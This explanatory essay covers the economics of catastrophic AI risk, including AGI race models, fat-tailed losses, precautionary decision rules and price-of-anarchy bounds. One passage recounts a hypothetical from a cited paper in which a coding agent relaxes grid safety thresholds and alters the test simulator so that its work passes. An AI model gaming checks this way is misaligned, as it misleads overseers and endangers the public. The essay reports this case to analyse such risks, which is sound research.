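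According to Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also shows that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending even if people not yet born count for nothing. By a rough calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves about 330,000 American lives in expectation, which are worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each.

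Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also implies a point at which to stop reducing risk. A government that counts only its living citizens will stop once the next reduction costs more than their lives are worth to it. An American government doing this leaves out about 96% of humanity and all future people, so it will stop too early by the standard of total welfare. Every government also has a reason to let others pay, as the ten outsiders did.

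### Racing towards an expected loss

Several recent models use standard economic tools to explain why firms might create a danger they would rather avoid. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry splits into more firms, it spends a larger share of its total resources on speed, which raises the risk of doom when AGI arrives.

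One paper finds that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

As an invented example, suppose that being first is worth 100 to a firm if all goes well, and that doom costs every firm 300, whichever firm causes it. With few firms the chance of doom is 20%, so winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. With many firms the chance is 30%, and winning is worth −20. At −20, a firm with no rivals would stop. But if a rival gets there first, the firm expects −90, because it faces the same chance of doom with no chance of the prize. It therefore keeps racing, because −20 is better than −90. Dziuda gave the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) a similar explanation: firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope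 to be the one that wins".

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra computing power may make the outcome safer because firms spend some of it on safety. A government that restricts access to chips could therefore reduce the risk in a market with many firms but increase it in one with few.

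*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as early as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A bigger catastrophe enlarges this region and deters no one. In the example above, raising the cost of doom from 300 to 600 lowers the value of winning to −40 even with few firms, but winning is still 70 better than losing.

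This result depends on how much one firm's restraint reduces the risk. In a single round of version B, a developer that slows down against a fast rival cuts the chance of ruin from 2% to 1%. Caution is therefore its better choice, whatever the rival does, once its loss from ruin exceeds 878. A large enough potential catastrophe deters a firm that can reduce the risk, but not one that believes its rivals will cause the catastrophe anyway. *Strategic Preemption* also finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. Firms would have to pay for the risk in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance, because nobody could collect damages afterwards.

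*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race. Three laboratories each choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower laboratory is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. The "takeoff" below is the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

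| Regime in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule maximises their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

Racing laboratories take more risk than the common rule would allow, for two reasons. Each ignores the harm that its speed does to the others' stakes, and each gains by taking the prize from a rival. If the contest for the prize is removed first, about 91% of the gap in risk closes. If each laboratory is first made to bear all the risk it creates, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. Either way, a tax on the risk alone leaves part of the incentive to race in place.

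The common rule leaves out consumers and outsiders, so the three laboratories would slow down in their own joint interest. This strongly supports the claim that a race can be inefficient by ordinary standards. However, the 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls his baseline illustrative. He chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed.

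Delay helps only if safety knowledge grows with time. Otherwise, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so the laboratories would not choose to do it and the common rule would not require it. Where safety research helps, competition may offset part of the benefit. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the racing risk only to about 54%, because the laboratories also race faster.

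Competition can also make firms deploy AI too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Calling a market inefficient therefore doesn't imply that every firm in it is moving too fast.

### Efficiency when machines make the choices

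The first welfare theorem is the usual reason for expecting competitive markets to be efficient. Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* restates it for economies in which AI systems act with some independence. Perrier expands a person's bundle to include rights over their own decisions as well as goods, and also tracks institutions, such as liability and verification rules. He sorts AI systems into four classes: tools, delegates that act for somebody else, self-directed agents, and beings whose welfare matters in its own right. Only the last two classes count alongside humans in judging efficiency.

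A competitive equilibrium is efficient in this wider sense if several conditions hold:

- The status of each AI system is settled before anyone trades.
- Markets or institutions cover every right that affects welfare.
- If a delegate's goals differ from its principal's welfare, an explicit cost corrects its choices.
- Nobody manipulates other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation.
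- Buyers can check the origin, quality and alignment of what they buy, and who is liable for it.
- Everyone takes prices as given and is locally nonsatiated, as in the ordinary theorem.

The familiar proof works again under these conditions. If every machine is a tool and everything else stays fixed, the result is the ordinary theorem.

In Perrier's examples, markets clear while people lose out. An AI shopping agent trained on unreliable feedback buys what its own objective favours. If that objective never differs from the principal's welfare by more than D, the principal loses at most 2D. A service can be cheap while it shapes its users' attention and desires. AI-written certificates can make genuine and fraudulent goods look alike, so both sell at the same price.

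The restated theorem gives defenders of standard economics a list of things to price or regulate, but no more assurance about today's AI industry than the original did. Perrier adds that when a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, though the outcome may still be efficient. His definition also compares only outcomes under the same institutions, so it leaves out a strict licensing system that would make everyone safer and richer unless the analyst adds that system as an alternative.

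### When the same arithmetic accepts the danger

A method that counts extinction as a very large loss can still justify a substantial risk of it. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how much risk people should accept. He found that if AI also reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking.

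How much risk of death from AI a person should accept depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Take a person with 40 years to live whose remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each year lived. Suppose AI would multiply their consumption overnight, and death has a utility of zero. They should accept any risk below 1 − 4.5/u, where u is the yearly utility of the higher consumption in the same units.

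| Utility of one year at c times current consumption | Highest acceptable risk if c is 10 | If c is 1,000 | If c has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 + ln c | 34% | 61% | Approaches 100% |
| 5.5 − 1/c | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 − 1/(2c²) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With the logarithm in the top row, utility rises without limit, so enough wealth can justify almost any gamble. In the other rows utility has a ceiling, and past a certain point more wealth hardly matters. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so if AI doubled the person's remaining years and left consumption unchanged, they should accept a risk of up to 50% under all three formulas, ignoring discounting.

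In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a future in which a benevolent AI runs a fast-growing economy with several in which AI takes over irreversibly and humanity dies out, either at once or later. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.) They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and, if it cannot be brought to zero, would often prefer not to build such AI at all. With realistic risk aversion, this preference reverses only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

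The assumed probability matters just as much. Growiec and Prettner report guesses that range from zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Forecasters on the website Metaculus estimate that AI adds about 8 percentage points to extinction risk this century. A risk of 8% would be acceptable in every cell of the table, but the table favors accepting the risk because it assumes the gains arrive overnight. A risk of 50%, the figure Growiec and Prettner give for Geoffrey Hinton, would be acceptable only with logarithmic utility and enormous gains.

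The curvature of the utility function matters much less for how much to spend on safety. In Jones's 2025 equation, logarithmic utility raises optimal spending from his baseline of 15.8% of GDP to about 18%, and a more sharply curved function, like the one in the bottom row, lowers it to about 14%. An annual discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 still gives about 11%. But if the initial risk is below about 0.24%, optimal spending is zero. The case for spending more on safety is therefore fairly robust if the risk is at least 1% and money can reduce it, while the case for or against building the technology depends heavily on the utility function.

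A small change to the two-developer game has a similar effect. Permanent speed was a poor choice partly because the danger never ended. Suppose instead that after ten fast rounds the developers reach a completely safe technology that gives everyone, including the outsiders, 13 a round forever. With δ at 0.99, each developer expects about 1,055 from this path and each outsider about 1,029, compared with 1,000 from permanent caution. The risky path therefore Pareto dominates caution in expectation, even though it carries an 18% chance of ruin.

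More patience doesn't reverse this. For the developers, up to 12 fast rounds are worth the risk when δ is 0.99, and the limit is still 12 when δ is 0.999. A more patient developer cares more about the future that ruin would destroy, but also about the better future that would follow if they survived the fast rounds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts gambles of this kind in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. His models allow for discounting and diminishing returns to extra years of healthy life, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

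Much of that conclusion comes from leaving out future people. Counting them doesn't change the highest acceptable risk if AI would benefit them in the same proportion as the present generation, because the possible gain grows along with the possible loss. But counting them does matter when humanity can wait and build the same technology more safely. Many people alive now would die during a 30-year delay, before they could benefit from it, while someone born a century from now would lose very little from the delay but everything from extinction.

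## The case for adding a separate rule against catastrophe

Calculating expected welfare requires a figure for how bad ruin would be. In a single round of version B, raising each developer's loss from ruin from 100 to 150 reverses the result. An analyst who can't defend one figure over the other can't say which choice is better. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst risks tend to pose this problem, because the evidence about them puts no limit on the expected loss. People who want a separate rule against catastrophe often start from his argument, although he didn't propose one.

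### The dismal theorem

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme events falls only slowly as the events get more extreme. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) gives examples. An event more than three standard deviations above the average happens 0.13% of the time under the bell-shaped normal distribution and 1.5% of the time under one common fat-tailed distribution. Past records are a poor guide to future ones when the tail is fat. The most intense hurricane on record exceeded the previous record by about 1%, but the second most damaging American hurricane since 1980 did 44% more damage than the third.

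Weitzman showed that limited data can produce a fat tail even if the underlying process has a thin one. He set today's consumption at 1 and let C be consumption about two centuries from now, net of climate damage.

1. People have constant relative risk aversion, which means that their utility from C is C^(1−η)/(1−η). The number η measures how much they dislike risk. If it is above 1, utility falls without limit as C approaches zero.
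2. The logarithm of C varies around a known average, but nobody knows how widely. People have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, which stand for scientific studies, and they start with a prior belief that favours no particular scale.
3. If they knew the spread and the distribution was normal, deep collapses would be rare enough to keep the expected loss finite. Since they don't know it, they have to average over every spread that fits the data, including some very large ones. The result is a Student's t distribution, which looks almost normal in the middle but has fat tails.
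4. As collapses get deeper, their probability falls as a power of the drop in log consumption, while the harm grows exponentially. The harm eventually outpaces the probability, so the average has no finite limit.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the problem. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Strictly, the theorem concerns the value of one extra, guaranteed unit of future consumption, which grows without limit as the lowest possible level of consumption approaches zero. If η is above 1, the same reasoning applies to the expected loss of utility.

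An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor. But suppose that C is equally likely to be anywhere between a floor c and 1, and that the loss of utility is 1/(2C²), which corresponds to an η of 3. Then

expected loss = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ 1/(2C²) dC, taken from c to 1, = 1/(2c).

The expected loss is determined by an arbitrary floor on consumption. It is 50 with a floor of 0.01 and 500,000 with a floor of one millionth. The two distributions are almost the same, since consumption has only about a 1% chance of falling below 0.01 under the lower floor, but that 1% accounts for 99.99% of the expected loss.

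Weitzman also uses a floor, which he calls ad hoc, and derives it from the value people place on survival. If η is 2 and a life is worth about 100 times annual consumption per head, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times annual consumption per head, the floor is 0.1%. He doesn't claim to know the right figure for civilisation.

### Removing the infinity

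The climate economist William Nordhaus thinks the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society with such a function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so he would treat a total collapse as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

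He also points out that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is fat enough or risk aversion is strong enough. In the example above, suppose that lower levels of consumption are less likely, with a probability density of 3C² between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then 1.5 without a floor, and a floor of 0.01 hardly changes it.

To estimate how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods and by more than half in 1.1% of country-years. Deeper slumps became rarer quickly enough to keep the value of extra consumption finite unless risk aversion (η) were about 4 or more, which he considers higher than the level observed in people. He also used ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by no more than about 12°C.

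The historical evidence is weakest for the events that matter most. Each slump in the record hit a country that could still trade with others or receive aid, and the record can't include human extinction because no one would have survived to write it. The tail of the distribution also seems to get fatter for larger disasters. Nordhaus estimated the tail exponent at 4.22 for all the disasters in his sample but 2.36 for declines of over 70%, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail.

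Nordhaus concludes that nobody has found a "loaded gun", meaning a real case in which the best policy keeps changing as the analysis includes increasingly extreme events. But he takes the theorem seriously as a warning, and mentions asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify attention to tail events. In the published version of his article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

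Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these objections. He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe, and that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by capping the losses or cutting off the distribution. But the result then depends on where the analyst sets the cap or cutoff. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in all his climate models. If that function gives absurd results at the extremes, the reassuring results of those models are fragile too.

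Weitzman still wants economists to do cost-benefit analysis. He warns them against both "Hamlet-like paralysis" and false precision, and asks them to report how their conclusions change under different assumptions about extreme outcomes. This is sensible advice for economists, but it doesn't give a government a rule for choosing between two policies.

More data may not resolve the dispute soon. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distribution of long-run warming has a fat tail in the relevant sense, and there is little or no evidence on how economies perform after 7°C of warming. There are no observations of extinction caused by AI, so an analyst has to rely even more on prior beliefs.

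Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the objections and finds that many defeat Weitzman's model but not slightly different ones. For example, some economists objected that an infinite value for the first unit saved for the future implies only that people should save something. Once they have saved a little, the value of saving more is finite. Millner answers that this assumes people can guarantee the future some consumption. With Weitzman's utility function and an η of at least 1, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite. If every policy leaves such a chance, saving more can't make the expected loss finite.

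Millner accepts only the objection about the utility function. Other functions give finite answers, and some make the tails fairly unimportant. But choosing between them means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for society, which he regards as an ethical and empirical question that climate economists had neglected.

Asking people for their own valuations may not prevent an infinite total loss. Millner proves that society's combined loss can be infinite even if every individual's loss is finite, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total. In an idealised, infinitely large population, half the people might value a certain collapse as a loss of 4, a quarter as a loss of 16, an eighth as a loss of 64, and so on. Each person's loss is finite, but the average loss is 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is infinite.

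The standard framework also has trouble with disasters that change the number of people, because it averages utility over whoever is alive. Millner prefers to subtract a fixed threshold from each person's utility and add up the results. This makes catastrophes count for less, so a more defensible welfare framework need not be more cautious.

Weitzman's theorem is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the expected loss from extinction, but a weaker reason to abandon expected utility, because the expected loss would be finite if there were a limit on how bad extinction could be. Some theorists hold that expected utility is the right standard only where the probabilities are known, and use other rules elsewhere.

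### Rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes

The simplest such rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In one round of version B, the worst outcome of joint speed is −100 and the worst outcome of joint caution is 10, so maximin favours caution. Maximin doesn't depend on probabilities, so it would still favour caution if the chance of ruin were one in a billion.

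The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). He thinks regulators can reasonably use it when they face a grave danger and can't assign it a probability, as long as the cost of avoiding the danger isn't too high. When they can estimate probabilities, he usually prefers that they weigh costs and benefits. His argument for maximin doesn't apply to Version B, which has a stated 2% chance of ruin, but it may apply to real decisions about AI.

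Maximin is more useful to a regulator than to a developer. A regulator who controls both firms can rule out ruin by making both of them cautious. A single developer can't, because its rival may be fast, so its worst outcome is −100 whatever it does. (The "guaranteed expected payoff" in the first section favoured speed because it averaged over the chance of ruin.)

A less extreme rule is to compare the averages of the worst 5% of cases. Financial analysts call this average expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. Under joint speed in version B, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% in which ruin occurs and another 3% in which each developer earns 13. The average is

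(0.02 × −100 + 0.03 × 13)/0.05 = −32.2,

compared with 10 under joint caution. The choice of 5% makes no difference here, since any share up to about 75% gives the same ranking. It matters more when ruin is rarer. If the chance of ruin were 0.1%, the average for joint speed would be 10.74 over the worst 5% of cases but 1.7 over the worst 1%, so the cut-off would decide the matter.

Nick Bostrom proposed a different rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), long before his paper on the timing of superintelligence. He suggests that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and offers it only as a rule of thumb. In one round of version B, the probability of an acceptable outcome is 98% under joint speed and 100% under joint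 caution. Over 50 rounds, it falls to 36% under joint speed and stays at 100% under joint caution.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000), the economist and mathematician Graciela Chichilnisky proposes axioms that require a ranking of gambles to be continuous and linear in utility and to respond to both frequent and rare events. Expected utility responds to frequent events, but it fails her test for rare ones if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. In that case, whenever one gamble is ranked above another, some probability is so small that changing the outcomes of events less likely than that can't reverse the ranking.

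In Version B, joint speed is ahead of joint caution by 0.74. An extra disaster would turn a payoff of 13 into −100, a loss of 113, so it would need a probability above about 0.65% to make joint speed worse than joint caution.

Chichilnisky proves that any ranking that meets her axioms is the sum of an ordinary expected utility and a term that depends only on what happens in events of vanishingly small probability. Her result requires infinitely many possible states of the world, which version B doesn't have. A rough equivalent is to put a small weight w on the worst outcome and the rest on the expected payoff. Joint speed then scores (1 − w) × 10.74 − 100w, which is below 10 once w exceeds about 0.7%. Her axioms require some weight on rare events but don't fix how much.

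All these rules favour caution in version B, but they would allow very different risks if the chance of ruin were lower or higher.

| Rule | Highest chance of ruin at which joint speed is at least as good as joint caution |
|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 2.65% |
| Expected payoff with a 1% weight on the worst outcome | 1.67% |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 0.13% |
| Maximin | 0 |
| Bostrom's rule | 0 |

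Bostrom's rule and maximin allow no risk here because there is no risk if all parties are cautious. The other rules still trade off safety against payoffs, so they look more practical for a government that wants both a rule against catastrophe and useful technology.

### Limiting what a machine can do

Someone who fully accepts expected welfare as a rule for society might still hesitate to build a very capable system that maximises it, because the designer has to write the objective down and will probably get something wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent with a fixed "consequentialist" objective, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

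In one example, a utility company asks a coding agent to run the software for an energy grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The agent earns an excellent score, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout is much higher. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do such damage, because it would lack the skill even to get its changes accepted.

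Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result an agent could expect if it knew nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. In the grid example, this roughly means leaving the current system alone. The lower baseline, which they assume is much worse, is the result a highly capable agent would achieve if it pursued a goal unrelated to the designer's.

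Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that the objective must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to identify many safe outcomes instead of just one.

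The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the objective.
- The true value of an outcome is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good says nothing about any other.

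The last condition is unrealistic because people judge similar outcomes similarly. Marklund and colleagues relax it by assuming that the designer's judgement carries over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The minimum has the same form as before, and they argue that it can still be very large.

The size of the minimum depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, pursuing an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01, and a is one in a billion. The minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out some safe outcome can take far less information than describing one completely. Their conclusion is persuasive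 only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among the outcomes a misdirected agent would produce.

One recommendation is to limit the agent's capability when the designer can't supply enough information. The limit is modeled as a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline policy, much as developers keep a language model close to its original version during later training. However little information the designer supplies, some objective and some strength of penalty provably make the agent more useful than an uninformed one, provided that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out differently. The proof doesn't give the right penalty strength or guarantee a large benefit.

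Marklund and colleagues' argument supports limiting how hard a machine pursues a fixed and imperfect objective. It doesn't support maximin or Bostrom's rule, because they judge the agent by expected value. The designer might also avoid the problem by correcting the objective as the agent works, but their theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also doesn't directly cover systems that stop learning before deployment, unless those systems behave as if they were still maximising an objective.

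### When every option is dangerous

Maximin is a clear guide only if some option avoids the worst outcome. Suppose an asteroid could ruin both developers in version B, with a probability of 0.1% per round, whatever they choose. The worst outcome is now −100 under both joint caution and joint speed, so maximin ranks them equally, even though the risk is 0.1% under caution and about 2.1% under speed. A common way to break such ties is to compare the second-worst outcomes. These are 13 for joint speed and 10 for joint caution, so the tie-break favours speed.

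Going ahead with AI could lead to disaster, but so could holding back, because better technology might prevent a pandemic or a war. Sunstein raises a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to prevent potentially serious harm without waiting for proof. He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing.

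Bostrom's rule avoids this paralysis because it still favours the option with the lower probability of ruin. But taken literally, it puts no limit on what people should give up for safety. It would require them to pay Nordhaus's $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid, however unlikely the collision, unless the spending itself created a greater risk.

The rule of averaging over the worst 5% of cases looks very cautious when the risk of ruin is low, but it has a less obvious weakness. Once that risk reaches 5%, all of those cases are ruin, and extra risk does not change the average. For example, someone who accepted the Metaculus estimate of 8 percentage points and applied the rule to the whole century would see no harm in raising the total risk to 20%.

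### What counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The definition can determine what his rule recommends. One example is the variant of version B in which ten fast rounds, with an 82% chance of survival, lead to a safe technology worth 13 a round. If only ruin counts as a catastrophe, permanent caution is certain to have an acceptable outcome, so the rule favours caution. If never reaching the technology also counts, permanent caution has no chance of an acceptable outcome, and the rule favours speed.

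The difference between 10 and 13 a round is too small to be a drastic loss. But some people believe that advanced AI could end most disease and poverty, and they might see giving it up forever as a drastic one. So two people could agree on every probability, both follow Bostrom's rule, and still recommend opposite policies.

Bostrom's rule also treats all acceptable outcomes alike, a feature the philosopher William MacAskill has criticized. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, he argues that people who care about the long term should pay more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. As an invented example, suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of survival but would achieve only 20% of its potential if it survived. The expected achievement is 18% of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 20%, while doubling the quality of the surviving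 future would raise it to 36%.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the criticism in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They argue that Bostrom's rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, because then only the chance of reaching one of the best futures matters. They doubt that futures fall into two such groups, since the result could be anywhere in between if, for example, groups with different values share the world's resources. They also argue that people may soon make lasting choices about institutions and values, so actions that don't affect the risk of extinction could still permanently change how good the future is.

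This criticism is a convincing reason not to use Bostrom's rule as a complete guide to the long-term future, but it is weaker against a narrower rule that limits the risk of extinction and leaves other choices to ordinary welfare reasoning. Because small risks accumulate, the narrower rule would have to limit the risk to about 0.02% per round to keep the total over 50 rounds below 1%.

### Agreement and fairness

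A separate rule can override a preference that everybody shares. In one round of version B, joint speed gives both developers a higher expected payoff, but each of the rules above requires caution. If those payoffs measure the developers' preferences and nobody else is affected, this violates the condition in Harsanyi's theorem that society should prefer what all its members prefer. When the ten outsiders count, the preference for speed is no longer unanimous, but expected welfare already favours caution without the extra rule.

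The rules also conflict with the axioms about individual choice that Harsanyi's theorem requires. One of these, continuity, implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a better payoff. People accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Maximin violates continuity, and so does Bostrom's rule when one option is completely safe.

Ranking options by their average over the worst 5% of cases violates the independence axiom, which requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it when both carry the same additional chance of the same outcome. The worst-5% rule ranks joint caution above joint speed. But if an unrelated disaster has a 10% chance of ruining everyone before either option can take effect, the rule ranks them equally. Chichilnisky avoids this problem by keeping her ranking linear, but someone has to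 choose a weight for it.

Defenders of these rules can reply that Harsanyi's axioms are less compelling when the stakes include extinction. Few people would let a majority, or even everyone now alive, gamble with the existence of future generations. But this reply relies on the interests of future people who were left out of the welfare calculation, and an economist could include them.

Avoiding catastrophe can also conflict with sharing risk fairly. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney considered a society that cares about the number of deaths and faces independent risks to different people. Suppose that either one of two people could bear a 20% risk of death, or each could bear a 10% risk.

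| How the risk is shared | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Each person bears 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Suppose two people could each face an independent 10% risk of death, or one could face a 20% risk and the other none. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases. Equal sharing is fairer, but it creates a 1% chance that both people die. Keeney proved that a society which always prefers the more equal division of risk must also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. A society that especially wants to avoid large death tolls has the opposite preference, so in his model no society can consistently have both aims.

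The conflict depends on the risks being independent. If a single lottery selected at most one victim, with a 10% chance for each person, the risk would be equal and the two people could never both die. Such arrangements are rarely available for physical hazards. A government may make a national disaster less likely by moving dangerous experiments to one remote town, but this exposes the town's residents to more than their share of the risk.

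## What the price of anarchy guarantees

Some theorists take a middle position. They accept that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone but point out that computer scientists already prove limits on how bad it can be. These worst-case guarantees are levels of performance that hold in every case within a stated set. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) asked how much performance a computer network loses because its users act selfishly and without coordination. They compared the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium, whereas earlier researchers had compared it with the best equilibrium.

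The resulting ratio is the price of anarchy. For welfare, it is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For costs, it is the total in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total. A ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as the best outcome. (Some papers turn the fraction upside down and report a percentage of the best total.)

The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes it as the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator can choose the equilibrium. The two ratios differ in version B of the two-developer game when the developers make permanent choices and δ is 0.99. Joint caution is worth 1,000 to each developer and joint speed is worth 360, and both are equilibria. The price of anarchy is 2,000/720, or about 2.8, while the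 price of stability is 1. The danger affects the price of anarchy here because the payoffs include the future rounds that ruin would cancel.

### Pigou's two roads

A standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Many drivers travel between two towns, which are connected by two roads. The first road always takes an hour, and the second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road never takes longer than the first, so everyone uses it and every journey takes an hour.

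A planner who could assign the drivers to roads would minimize the average journey time, x × x + (1 − x) × 1 hours, by setting x to one half. Half the drivers would then take an hour and the other half 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic. *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (2014) notes that Pigou's two-road network reaches this limit.

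The limit disappears if delays can rise more steeply. Suppose the second road takes x^d hours. When d is high, the road stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. All the selfish drivers still use it.

| Steepness d | Drivers the planner keeps off the second road | Average journey under the planner | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 4 | 33% | 28 minutes | 2.15 |
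| 10 | 21% | 17 minutes | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 3.3 minutes | 18.3 |

The ratio grows without limit as d increases. Some catastrophes have costs of this shape, staying close to zero up to a threshold and becoming enormous beyond it. An analyst who can't rule out such thresholds in advance can't use the 4/3 guarantee, or any other finite guarantee that depends on costs rising gradually.

### Players who are still learning

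A bound on equilibria is of little use if the players never reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many bounds still hold in that case, because their proofs barely use the assumption of equilibrium.

Let s be any outcome of a game and s\* the best one. Write Cᵢ for player i's cost and C for the total. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if

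Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ × C(s\*) + μ × C(s)

for every pair of outcomes. On the left, each player in turn switches to its part in s\* while all the others stay put, and the analyst adds up what the switchers would pay. If λ and μ are small, no player can suffer very much from what the others do.

The bound takes three steps.

1. The total C(s) is the sum of the players' costs.
2. If s is a Nash equilibrium, no player would pay less by switching, so C(s) is no greater than the sum on the left of the inequality.
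3. By smoothness, C(s) is therefore at most λC(s\*) + μC(s). Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s\*), provided μ is below 1.

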